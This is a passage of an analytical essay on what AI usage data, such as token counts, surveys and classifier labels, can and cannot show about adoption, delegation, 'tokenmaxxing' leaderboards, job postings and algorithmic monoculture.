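Usage logs cover only people who used the product, while surveys can also reach people who never use AI and can ask about every provider at once. Counts and colleagues cite two American surveys. The Real-Time Population Survey found that 23 percent of workers used AI for work at least weekly in 2024, and a Gallup poll put the figure at 19 percent in 2025. Weekly use is unlikely to have fallen in that year, so the gap probably comes from differences in the surveys' samples or wording.

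In its study, OpenAI compares its customers with 11,784 public companies that have no ChatGPT Enterprise account. It cannot tell whether any of those companies use Claude or Copilot throughout the business. Official business surveys of whether firms use AI, such as the US Census Bureau's, would fill that gap. But a yes-or-no answer, like a count of active users, does not show how intensively a firm uses AI.

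Surveys and usage logs can both be accurate while showing very different growth. According to Gallup, the share of US employees who used AI at work at least a few times a year doubled between 2023 and 2025, to 40 percent. That share cannot exceed 100 percent, but token volume has no such limit. Once most employees use AI, nearly all further growth will be in how much they use it, which a survey question about whether they use it does not measure.

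Anthropic has compared surveys and usage logs directly by linking survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their own sessions. It asked users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, then compared their answers with "observed exposure", the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude, according to its logs. Occupations that scored higher on one measure tended to score higher on the other, which is some evidence that the index ranks occupations sensibly. But users consistently reported a higher share than the logs showed.

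Survey respondents reported what AI *could* do, while the logs record what people had it do, so comparing the two does not establish Anthropic's conclusion that respondents "use AI for more than we give it credit for". An accountant may believe that Claude could prepare a tax return and still prepare every return herself. Anthropic offers two other explanations for the difference: people don't do every task that O*NET lists for their occupation, and the survey mostly reached people who use AI more than others do. Some respondents probably also use rival products, and Claude's logs would not include that use.

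The linked survey also shows a weakness in matching conversations to occupations. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions, presumably because managers mostly use Claude for other things. Counts and colleagues found the same problem with editing, which takes up a far larger share of Copilot use than of work in the industries they studied. Almost everyone with an office job edits text, but O*NET lists editing as a task for only a few occupations. When a nurse uses Claude to tidy up a memo, the index may record a copy editor's task. A high score for an occupation therefore doesn't mean that its members use AI a lot.

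In November 2026 Anthropic compared how scientists use Claude with what they consider important. Data analysis was the most common use, at 33.7 percent of 207,049 research sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, but surveyed scientists ranked generating ideas and gathering data as more important for results.

None of these samples resembles the general population. About 30 percent of Anthropic's respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, which make up 4 percent of US employment, and only 12 percent were women. People almost never use Copilot chat for moving objects or general physical activity, which together make up 23 percent of work in the US labour market. Weighting the respondents to match the workforce would correct the mix of occupations and sexes, but the builders who answer a survey for Claude users probably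 still differ from most builders.

### When the classifier is wrong

Random error is tiny in samples this large. For a share near 45 percent in a million conversations, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.1 percentage points. But a larger sample does not reduce the error from a model that consistently misclassifies a certain kind of conversation.

A change of classifier can also look like a change in behaviour. The share of directive conversations rose from 27 percent in January 2025 to 39 percent in August, then fell to 32 percent in November. Between the last two samples, Anthropic switched the classifier from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. It says such switches usually have modest effects, and suggests that new features encouraged more collaborative use. Running both classifiers on the November sample would show how much of the seven-point fall came from the switch.

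Anthropic checked its January 2026 questions against a human researcher's answers on a small set of chatbot conversations, which it could read because the users had submitted feedback. For API traffic, it used internal and artificial examples. It claims only "directional accuracy", meaning that tasks with higher complexity scores, for example, should generally be more complex, even if the scores are wrong. That is enough to compare software development with meal planning, but not to treat an estimate of 3.1 hours saved or spent as a measurement.

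Missing context may also affect the answers. Claude judged 67 percent of chatbot conversations successful but only 49 percent of API records. Anthropic suggests that chatbot users do better because they can clarify and correct. But an API record may show only the middle of a job, and such a record will often look unfinished even if the job was completed.

If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation and don't allow the answer "nothing", it will find something wrong with all of them, even where nothing did go wrong. Anthropic's appendix gives a hypothetical example in which Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and concludes that someone who wants book recommendations prefers sedentary activities. The Anthropic Economic Index avoids this problem when classifying patterns of collaboration by letting Claude choose none of the five, which it did for 3 percent of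 conversations in November 2025.

### Companies that measure themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all benefit if their products appear useful and widely used. This can influence how researchers interpret a result even when the numbers are accurate. Counts and colleagues, who all work for Microsoft, found that bankers use Copilot to check data quality much less than the amount of such work in banking would suggest. They say this use may grow if Copilot can do the work well enough. But bankers may also have tried it and not trusted the answers.

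One response is to bring in outside co-authors. OpenAI's study has five authors, including two professors at Columbia and the Wharton School, but both professors worked on it as paid contractors for OpenAI. The study also used only a random sample of the matched public companies, to limit what it revealed about OpenAI's business.

Anthropic releases data from its index, and economists have used the index's labels for automation and augmentation to study employment. In 2026 it also let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR, design their own studies. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that each group received results from about 250,000 conversations and could publish findings that were inconvenient for the company. The Stanford group found that over half of conversations involved consequential work (work that affects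 other people or is hard to undo), which token counts could not have shown.

The partners were still not fully independent. Anthropic chose partners it already knew, paid for the analysis and had the final say over which data they received. It removed or redacted between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the groups of conversations in each study, mostly to protect privacy or to avoid revealing ways around its safeguards. The partners also had to rely on Claude's answers about conversations they could not read. They could test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude.

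METR's study depends on Claude's estimates of how long programming tasks would take without AI. To check such estimates, METR compared them with completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. Researchers could similarly test the index's other labels by asking volunteers to share their conversations and say what they did with the answers.

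## What happens when token use becomes a target

Goodhart's law is the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) applies it to employers that encourage staff to compete on token use. An employer that only observes token use can learn which teams have taken up AI, because employees have little reason to use more tokens than their work requires. Once the employer ranks or rewards people by token use, the count starts to include tokens that employees used only to raise it.

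Token counts are unusually easy to raise because the employer pays for the tokens and the employee hardly needs to be present while an agent uses them. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, estimates that a single agent running continuously uses 700 million tokens a week, according to a New York Times column that also ran in The Star as *More! More! More! Tech workers max out their AI use* (2026). In *The Pulse*, Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, compares token counts to lines of code, an older measure of programmers' productivity. Programmers could inflate that measure with throwaway code, but before AI they had to type the code themselves.

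### Tokenmaxxing

In early 2026, technology workers began to use the term "tokenmaxxing" for using as many tokens as possible. The best-known case was at Meta, where an employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude. It covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend", according to Munis (2026). Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. Gergely Orosz estimates the cost as $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, and perhaps over $100 million after discounts.

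That averages about 708 million tokens per employee, including those who never write code. The engineer in Vartziotis and colleagues' study, a heavy user of Claude Code, used about 425 million in the same length of time. High use doesn't prove waste, but engineers at Meta told Orosz that many colleagues ran an agent that used huge numbers of tokens and achieved little. They also said that people at the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work.

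Fear of a low score could matter more than the wish for a high one. A Microsoft engineer told Orosz that they asked AI questions the documentation already answered and had it prototype features nobody intended to build. The engineer wanted to avoid seeming to use too little AI and did not care about the company's leaderboard. Salesforce showed its engineers a minimum expected spend, at one point $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another coding tool. Engineers could also look up their colleagues' spending, and many aimed for slightly above the average, which would keep rising if everyone did the same.

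Amazon had a target for more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Some employees built a leaderboard, KiroRank, and others ran agents on pointless tasks to climb it. Amazon had told staff token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several told the Financial Times they worried managers watched it anyway, as Roytburg reports. One employee padded their use after a reviewer said they were not using enough AI, according to Mediaweek.

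Many heavy users were doing real work. Most of those the New York Times interviewed were building or maintaining large programs and generally said AI made them more productive. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result.

### Limits and budgets

Meta's leaderboard came down in April, within days of the first news report about it, and Amazon closed its own, KiroRank, on 29 May. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it tracks token use to understand costs and discourages managers from using it to measure developers' productivity. In June, Meta told about 6,000 employees that it would set token budgets and limits, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026). AT&T also capped employees' use (Constantin, *Tokenminimizing*, 2026), and Microsoft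 followed with its own limits by August (Moore, *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'*, 2026).

Uber, which had also ranked engineers by their use of AI, spent its entire 2026 budget for Claude Code by April. It then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). The overspending is weak evidence of padding because, as Willison (2026) points out, Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents would become.

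Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, gave better evidence that the extra tokens achieved little when he said in May that it was very hard to connect the company's AI statistics with more useful features for customers. By August, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, was reporting that four times as many employees used the most advanced AI tools and that each token cost less, partly because of better caching. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that Naga did not say whether Uber's total use had risen or fallen.

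Budgets can distort token counts in the opposite direction. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) reports that employees at some companies with Microsoft 365 draft ideas in its free Copilot chat before spending metered tokens on Claude or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This lowers their employer's metered count, although they rely on AI as much as before.

### The same software with ten times the tokens

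Suppose two teams each ship the same 40 changes to a program in a month. Team A uses 7 million tokens per change and Team B uses 70 million. Both pay an average of $1 per million tokens.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes shipped | 40 | 40 |
| Tokens | 280 million | 2.8 billion |
| Cost | $280 | $2,800 |

A leaderboard of token use would rank Team B first, although both teams produced the same software. Token counts are a better guide to cost than to output, but still a rough one. Team B used ten times as many tokens as Team A, but its bill would be less than ten times as large if a larger share of its tokens came from the cache.

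Ranking the teams by token use could reverse their actual order of reliance on AI. Team A's engineers may have stopped writing code themselves and be unable to ship anything without the model. Team B, which uses more tokens, may write its code by hand and leave agents running overnight on prototypes that it throws away. If the model then failed for a week, only Team B would deliver on time. But Team B's token count would be the same if the extra tokens came instead from agents that test every change before it ships, and in that case Team B would also rely on AI, to check its work.

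If Team A padded its use to match Team B's, the two teams' combined total would rise by 82 percent without any more software.

Jellyfish's *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026) matched token use with merged changes (edits accepted into a project's main code) for about 7,500 developers in early 2026. The median developer used about 7 million tokens per merged change, and those in the top tenth used about 69 million. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' work, describes this as nearly ten times the tokens for about twice the throughput. But the tenfold figure is per change, so a developer who also merges twice as many changes uses about twenty times the tokens in total.

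Jellyfish also compared developers by their spending on AI. Over three months, the top fifth spent $1,822 each and merged 23 changes on average, while the bottom fifth spent about $3 each and merged 11. The bottom fifth could therefore ship software with almost no AI. The comparison does not show that tokens doubled anyone's output, because more productive developers may choose to use more AI.

### Attempts at a better measure

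In August 2026, Wong, Das and Dhami (2026), in *The Token Efficiency Index*, proposed scoring organisations from 0 to 100 on how efficiently they spend tokens. The index combines three ratios:

- *Cache hit rate* is the share of input tokens that the model reads from the cache.
- *Cache amortization ratio* is the logarithm of the number of tokens read from the cache divided by the number written to it.
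- *Premium model share* is the share of tokens that go through the most expensive third of models. Here a lower value is better.

The index compares each organisation with 500 random groups of 15 from the sample. Each comparison weights the ratios in the way that gives that organisation its best result. The organisation's final score is the average across all the comparisons.

The data come from Tokscale, a public leaderboard of token use. Developers choose to join it, so those in the sample are unlikely to be typical, and some may be tokenmaxxing. The sample contains 75 accounts in 39 organisations, and 20 of the organisations have only one account. The scores also barely separate most organisations, since 36 of the 39 scored above 90.

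A deeper problem is that the index does not measure output. In the 40-step bug fix described earlier, 95.4 percent of the agent's input came from the cache. If the agent needlessly took 80 steps to fix the same bug, that share would rise to 97.6 percent, and the number of cache reads per write would roughly double. The wasteful run would score better on two of the three ratios. A team scores worse on the third ratio for using an expensive model even when the task needs one, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge. The index may help a company find savings (all three authors work at Yasu, which offers a dashboard for AI costs), but a high score does not mean that the tokens achieved anything.

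Amazon replaced its token ranking with "normalized deployments", which The Decoder describes as useful AI-generated code. This metric is a much closer measure of output than token counts, but engineers could still raise it by releasing their work in smaller pieces, unless the normalisation corrects for that.

Companies can also keep counting tokens but have someone look at the work behind a high count. Shopify built a token leaderboard in 2025, the first that Orosz knows of, and later renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asks the biggest spenders what they are building, so an engineer who inflated their token use would risk having to explain it. Shopify can also cut off a user whose spending spikes within a day, which has caught runaway agents.

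Amazon takes a similar view in its October 2026 guidelines, according to Tech Times' *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026). The company calls usage metrics "deeply flawed" but accepts that they can correlate with useful output. It tells engineers that discovering AI does not help with their work is "a finding, not a failing", and it encourages managers to check whether teams that use a lot of AI deliver more.

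### Incentives for companies that sell AI

Companies that sell AI benefit when token use rises, whatever the reason. Tokenmaxxing increased the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026). The chief executive of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, said something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 a year was not using $250,000 worth of tokens. AI companies have given trophies to their heaviest users.

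Token totals also help these companies persuade investors that demand justifies their spending on data centres. Product design and counting rules can raise a published total even when customer demand hasn't grown. There is no good evidence that any company has changed either to impress investors. Companies can also choose which figures to announce. In early 2026, OpenAI said that Codex's weekly users had tripled since the start of the year and that its token use had risen fivefold. A company publishing only one of those figures would probably choose token use, because it grew more.

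Offering a model for free can raise it in OpenRouter's rankings and earn its developer publicity before the developer starts charging. But the people who use the free model want its answers, unlike someone who uses tokens only to raise a count.

### How much of the total is padding?

Huang and colleagues think the reports of tokenmaxxing are overblown. They spoke to people at more than 50 companies and concluded that the problems at Meta and Uber came from poor incentives that they did not find elsewhere. They estimate that even Meta accounts for only 3 to 5 percent of Anthropic's business. However, their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells forecasts of AI spending to investors. Managers also may not know which employees are padding their token use.

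Tokenmaxxing probably did little to inflate worldwide totals. Meta's tokens were less than 1 percent of the monthly volume that Google and China together reported in spring 2026, so even if Meta wasted all of them, excluding them would hardly change the world total. Token use also kept growing after the leaderboards closed. The rate at which Google's API processed tokens rose by about two-thirds between May and October, while several of the best-known tokenmaxxing companies were restricting use.

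Padding could still distort narrower statistics. Meta's 30-day count was equal to about two-thirds of OpenRouter's entire traffic in April. Huang and colleagues attribute over 70 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's recurring revenue to coding, where most of the reported padding took place. A few people can also make a large difference. One Meta employee used roughly 280 billion tokens in the 30 days, about 400 times the company's average. A comparison of token use between programmers and accountants, or between Meta and a bank, could therefore be badly wrong even if padding is a tiny part of the world total.

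Employers already have the data to estimate how much of their token use was padding. Amazon could compare token use and shipped code before and after it closed its KiroRank leaderboard. If token use fell by 30 percent and the amount of useful code stayed the same, about 30 percent of the earlier use was probably padding. New models and spending limits also changed how people used AI during 2026, so Amazon would need to make the same comparison for teams that had ignored the leaderboard.

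Meta could measure padding more directly, because its engineers can view the prompts their colleagues send to AI. Reviewers could sample sessions at random, with each session's chance of selection proportional to its token count, and check whether anyone used the output. The result would estimate the share of tokens, rather than the share of sessions, whose output went unused.

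## Can usage data show how much work is delegated?

Delegation means handing a model a whole task, including choices about how to do it. Even if nobody pads their use, rising tokens per user suggest that models are doing more of the work on their own only if token counts track delegation.

### Three parts of delegation

How much someone delegates depends on how big the task is, how many choices they leave to the model, and how often they check the work before it is finished. Researchers usually measure a task's size by how long it would take a skilled person. A manager who tells an agent to plan the company's move to a new office and doesn't look at the plan until a week later has delegated a lot in all three respects.

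Asking for advice differs from delegating because the task stays with the person. A manager who asks a chatbot what to look for in a lease and then negotiates it herself may rely heavily on the answer, but she has not delegated the negotiation. Automating a fixed step also differs from delegating because it leaves the model almost nothing to choose. A company might have a model sort a million emails a day into "complaint" and "other" with nobody checking, but people have already decided what happens to each kind.

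Some cases fall between a fixed step and delegated work. Suppose an online shop has a model answer its customer reviews. Each reply would take a person about a minute, but the model decides whether to apologise or offer a refund, and nobody reads the replies before they appear. At 3,000 replies a month, the shop has handed over either 3,000 one-minute tasks or one 50-hour job, depending on whether the replies are counted separately or together. A log of requests would record only the one-minute tasks.

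### Autonomy scores

Anthropic scores Claude's autonomy in a conversation from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). In the June edition of its index, Anthropic found that types of output with higher average autonomy tended to have higher median token use, with a correlation of 0.68. Apps, games and presentations involved a lot of autonomy, while calculations and translations involved little. Conversations that produced apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation used about a fifth as many.

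This is evidence that token counts partly reflect delegation, but it compares types of output, not individual conversations. Two people making the same thing could show the opposite pattern, because every correction adds tokens and reduces delegation. In the June data, conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third. Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn, and people took 1.53 times as many turns. These ratios multiply to 2.05, which is nearly the whole difference in tokens. The extra turns contributed more than the longer replies, so much of the higher count came from people staying involved.

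The choice of product also affects delegation. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on autonomy than conversations in the chatbot and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more in Claude Code when they made the same kinds of things, and the rest came from their making different things. The median chatbot or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. The gap was still 0.26 points when Anthropic compared only sessions that used its Sonnet models, so more capable models do not fully explain it.

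A gap of 0.37 is modest on a five-point scale, and the score may depend partly on length. Claude assigns the score after reading the conversation and might treat a long stretch without human messages as a sign of autonomy.

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) avoids this problem by varying how much a coding agent has to work out for itself. When the researchers cut a full specification down to a plain description of the problem, token use rose on every task they measured, by 29.7 percent on average. The software to be fixed was the same, so leaving more to the agent seems to raise token use. But the effect is far too small to detect in a single job, since Bai and colleagues found that two runs of the same problem can differ 30-fold in the tokens they use.

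### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures more directly which choices users leave to the model. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 and attributed each to the person or to Claude. People made about 70 percent of planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, while Claude made about 80 percent of execution decisions, such as which files to change.

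Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average. The average was about eight when people made more than 80 percent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions. A provider can count actions per prompt without reading any text, and can therefore estimate roughly who is making most of the decisions.

The count also depends on the user's expertise. A typical prompt from someone the classifier rated a novice produced about 600 words of output, compared with 3,200 for an expert. An accountant who spells out every rule a script must follow leaves fewer choices to the model than a beginner who just asks for a script. Yet the accountant may get several times as much output.

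The study covers only interactive sessions. Anthropic says non-interactive use, where software starts the agent, is a substantial share of activity. People probably check the agent's work least often in non-interactive use.

### Codex and ChatGPT

Comparing the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent, with that of ChatGPT is another way to separate delegation from conversation. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) did this for the 28 days to 11 June 2026. Its authors were OpenAI employees and academics, two of whom were paid OpenAI contractors.

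| Group | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisational users | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | almost all | 99.8% |

Among individuals, the average Codex user generated at least 20 times as many tokens on Codex as the average active user generated on ChatGPT:

(16.5 / 1) / (83.5 / 100) ≈ 20

The study counts only output tokens, so an agent that rereads its context does not inflate these shares. But the shares only show how much of the output came from Codex, which is designed for delegation but also used for other things. About 60 percent of Codex turns called an external tool, compared with 22 percent of ChatGPT turns. A quick question typed into Codex raises Codex's share, while a report that ChatGPT compiles from 50 websites lowers it.

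The shares also depend heavily on a few people. Codex produced 88.3 percent of all output tokens from engineers with organisational accounts, but only 26.8 percent of the average engineer's. For legal staff, the figures were 17.6 and 1.9 percent. The total gives most weight to the heaviest users, so the average is a better guide to how many people have moved to agents.

OpenAI's own staff are an extreme case. The median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June, while those at the 99th percentile were averaging about 71 hours a day, the equivalent of three agents working around the clock. The median researcher's monthly output tokens rose more than 50-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. OpenAI does not limit its employees' use, and the researchers probably did not have 50 times as much work to delegate. Johnston and colleagues suggest that standard measures such as active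 users and message volume may become less informative as agents spread, and that future studies may need to track the complexity and output of delegated tasks.

### The agentic share on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's data cover many companies' models, but they identify agents only by tool calls. In their paper on agents, Borri and colleagues count all the tokens of a response as agentic if the response ends in a call to an external tool. By that definition, the agentic share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.3 percent in January 2025 to 8.5 percent in September 2025 and 76.8 percent in September 2026. (The first figure is slightly too low, because the records of agentic tokens begin on 18 January.)

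A tool call is not the same as a delegated task. A model may make one to look up tomorrow's weather, and software that sorts emails can have the model return each label through a tool call. A model could also write an entire business plan without calling any tools.

Long contexts make the share a poor estimate of how many tasks people delegate. Take the earlier 40-step bug fix, which used 1.39 million tokens, and suppose that every step except the last ended in a tool call. If the same customer also asked 100 ordinary questions at 2,000 tokens each, the agentic share would be

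1,326,000 / 1,590,000 ≈ 83%

although only one of the 101 tasks went to an agent. If the agent kept only the last ten steps in its context, as in the earlier example, the share would drop to 76 percent. The customer would have delegated exactly as much.

The early figures are also erratic. The share fell from 15.4 percent in May 2025 to 8.5 percent in June, when the number of agentic tokens dropped by almost half. Developers are unlikely to have taken back half of the work they had delegated. A single large customer could have caused the drop by leaving or changing its software.

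The later rise is too large to explain this way. Between September 2025 and September 2026, agentic tokens grew 204-fold and other tokens 5.7-fold. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, the number of tokens per agentic task would have had to grow about 36 times as much as the number per other task. Agents did use longer contexts, but probably not to that extent, so OpenRouter's customers almost certainly gave agents a much larger share of their tasks. Task labels also support this. Agent and coding tasks made up 66.5 percent of tokens in the labelled sample from June to October 2026, close to the 71 percent that ended in tool calls from June to September.

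### Estimating the hours of human work

Token use is only loosely related to a task's difficulty, and *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports that token use also depends on the programming language and the software around the model. Researchers therefore try to estimate a task's size separately, by asking a model how long a person would have needed to do it.

Johnston and colleagues had GPT-5 mini estimate how much hands-on time an experienced person would need for each request. They used a 0.1 percent sample of individual accounts whose users had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. The share of Codex users who sent at least one request estimated to take a person an hour or more rose from 35.4 percent in December 2025 to 70.2 percent in May 2026. For requests estimated at eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1 to 25.6 percent.

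These shares would rise even if tasks stayed the same size, because someone who sends more requests is more likely to include a long one. If each request were independent and as likely to be long as before, the number of requests per user would have to grow by these factors to explain the two increases:

one hour: ln(1 − 0.702) / ln(1 − 0.354) ≈ 2.8

eight hours: ln(1 − 0.256) / ln(1 − 0.021) ≈ 14

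Heavier use could plausibly explain the one-hour figure, but it would explain the eight-hour figure only if requests per user had risen 14-fold, which is much less likely. If the time estimates are sound, the eight-hour figure is therefore good evidence that people were asking for bigger tasks.

The researchers tested the model's estimates on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. But contest problems are short and self-contained, so the test provides little evidence about day-long office tasks. The estimates also measure what people asked for, whether or not they got it. A request for a complete accounting system counts as weeks of work even if the user receives a broken one and gives up.

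Anthropic instead estimated what the work in each Claude Code session would cost on a freelance marketplace. The average value rose by 27 percent between October 2025 and April 2026. This is compatible with OpenAI's much larger figure, a twelvefold rise in users with eight-hour requests. If very large requests are still rare, the number of people who have ever sent one can multiply without changing the average much.

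Another measure is the number of hours that agents run. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agents at the company ran for six hours for every hour its employees worked. But an agent may finish in ten minutes what would take a person a day, or run all night without fixing a small bug. Agent hours are more useful for judging how closely people can check the work. Even non-technical staff at Anthropic would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

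### Agents and job postings

If companies are delegating work that they used to hire people for, they should advertise fewer jobs. Borri and colleagues tested this in November 2026. They didn't know which companies used agents, so they inferred each company's exposure from its share price, much as in the earlier stock-market study, but they counted only agentic tokens and used a 26-week window. Shares of companies with high exposure, or a high β, tend to beat the market when agentic tokens on OpenRouter grow unusually fast. The method assumes that investors collectively know something about how agents will affect each company.

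The researchers then counted 34.8 million US job postings from 1,784 listed companies. They compared each company's average monthly postings over the following months with its average over the previous three, controlling for industry, size, profitability and other characteristics. Companies whose agentic exposure was one standard deviation higher had 2.11 percent lower growth in postings over six months and 3.20 percent lower growth over nine. Exposure to AI use in general did not predict postings once the analysis included agentic exposure. Agentic tokens therefore seem to provide information about job postings that total tokens lack.

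Share prices and hiring can also move together for other reasons, for example because investors foresee a company's troubles before it stops recruiting. Borri and colleagues therefore compared job postings before and after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable version of its agent, on 29 September 2025. They fixed each company's exposure at its level three days before the release and used July to September as the baseline for postings. Exposure was unrelated to postings before the release. Afterwards, more exposed companies had lower growth in postings in every month to June 2026. Over six months, the difference was 4.73 percent per standard deviation of exposure, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.6 to 7.8.

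When the researchers also controlled for exposure to AI in general, the six-month difference was 4.15 percent, or about 82 of the 2,006 jobs that an average company in the sample would have advertised. It varied by type of job:

| Type of posting | Difference for this type | Difference for the company's other postings |
|---|---|---|
| Senior titles | −0.39% | −4.54% |
| Six or more years' experience | +1.49% | −4.87% |
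| Junior titles | −4.97% | −3.69% |

The estimates in the first two rows for senior and experienced staff are not significantly different from zero. The gap between the two columns is significant in both rows, but the gap for junior titles is not. The study therefore gives better evidence that companies kept looking for senior people than that junior people lost out more than everyone in between. Continued demand for senior people would fit the pattern in Claude Code, where people do most of the planning themselves and hand over the execution.

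### Other explanations for the fall in postings

The link between agentic tokens and delegated work is still indirect, because a company with a high β may never have used an agent. Borri and colleagues checked the measure against company filings and found that companies with a β one standard deviation higher were 1.39 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in the next six months, compared with an average likelihood of 5.5 percent. This gives the measure some support, although a company can mention agents without giving them any work.

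The event study assumes that, without Claude Code 2.0, postings at more and less exposed companies would have followed similar paths. Similar paths before the release make this more plausible, but something else could still have made them diverge afterwards. The 26 weeks used to measure each company's exposure began just before the US tariff announcements of April 2025, which moved share prices sharply. If agentic token volume happened to grow in weeks when tariff news was good, some companies' β would partly measure their sensitivity to trade policy, which could also affect hiring. The 2.11 percent estimate is less vulnerable to this problem because it combines exposures from many windows.

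The pattern across occupations fits poorly with the idea that agents replaced workers. In the event study, postings for production, transport and moving jobs fell by 2.80 percent per standard deviation of exposure, slightly more than the 2.27 percent for management, business, science and arts jobs, even though coding agents can't do physical work such as driving a lorry. Postings in the occupations most exposed to AI did not fall significantly more than others, and the estimates for technology and telecom companies were close to zero. Borri and colleagues conclude that the effect is widespread, but companies that investors link to agents may have cut hiring of every kind, perhaps to save money.

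Exposure to agentic tokens on open-weight models did not predict job postings, although these models processed 72 percent of the tokens for agent tasks in OpenRouter's 2026 sample. If agentic tokens measured delegated work regardless of the model, this exposure should have predicted postings too. Investors may have paid more attention to closed models, or companies may have used closed models for the work that most affects hiring.

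Even if agents caused the fall, the study compares more exposed companies with less exposed ones, so it does not give the total number of jobs lost across the economy. A company can also advertise fewer jobs because fewer people are leaving. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory had found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate. That is compatible with fewer postings if companies keep their existing staff but do not replace those who leave. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies described few layoffs but reduced hiring. All 58 use Claude, so the interviews cannot show whether hiring fell less at companies without AI.

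## Can usage data show monoculture?

When many organisations delegate the same kind of decision to the same model, they all make the same mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on one algorithm, and compare it to farming, where a single disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extend the term to systems that are only similar, for example because they learned from the same data. If forty banks use such systems to read loan applications, and the systems all misread self-employed people's income, all forty banks could turn down the same self-employed baker.

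Market concentration, in which a few sellers have most of the business, is different from monoculture. Five companies with a fifth of the market each could sell models that make the same mistakes, and the models sold by a single company could differ in theirs. Usage data record which model handled a request, so they describe concentration directly, but they can show monoculture only to the extent that a model's name predicts its mistakes.

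### How a better shared algorithm can make decisions worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan show that monoculture can do harm even without a shock that makes the shared system fail. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate than the evaluator but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

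Suppose there are three applicants, one good and two hopeless. A human evaluator ranks the good one first 50 percent of the time, and second or third 25 percent of the time each. The algorithm ranks her first 60 percent of the time, and second or third 20 percent each. A firm's chance of hiring her is then:

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 40.6% | 37.5% |
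| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40.0% |

Each firm is better off using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both adopt it, each has a 40 percent chance of hiring the good applicant, slightly worse than if both had kept their evaluators. When the algorithm ranks a hopeless applicant first, the firm that hires second has to use the same flawed list, whereas a second evaluator would have assessed the applicants independently.

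Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen at any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top applicant on either list must be better on average than the second applicant on that list. The firm that hires second must also do better when the firm that hires first ranks applicants less accurately.

The harm disappears if the algorithm is good enough. If it ranked the good applicant first 70 percent of the time, second 15 percent and third 15 percent, both firms would gain by sharing it. Their usage records would look the same whether sharing the algorithm helped or hurt.

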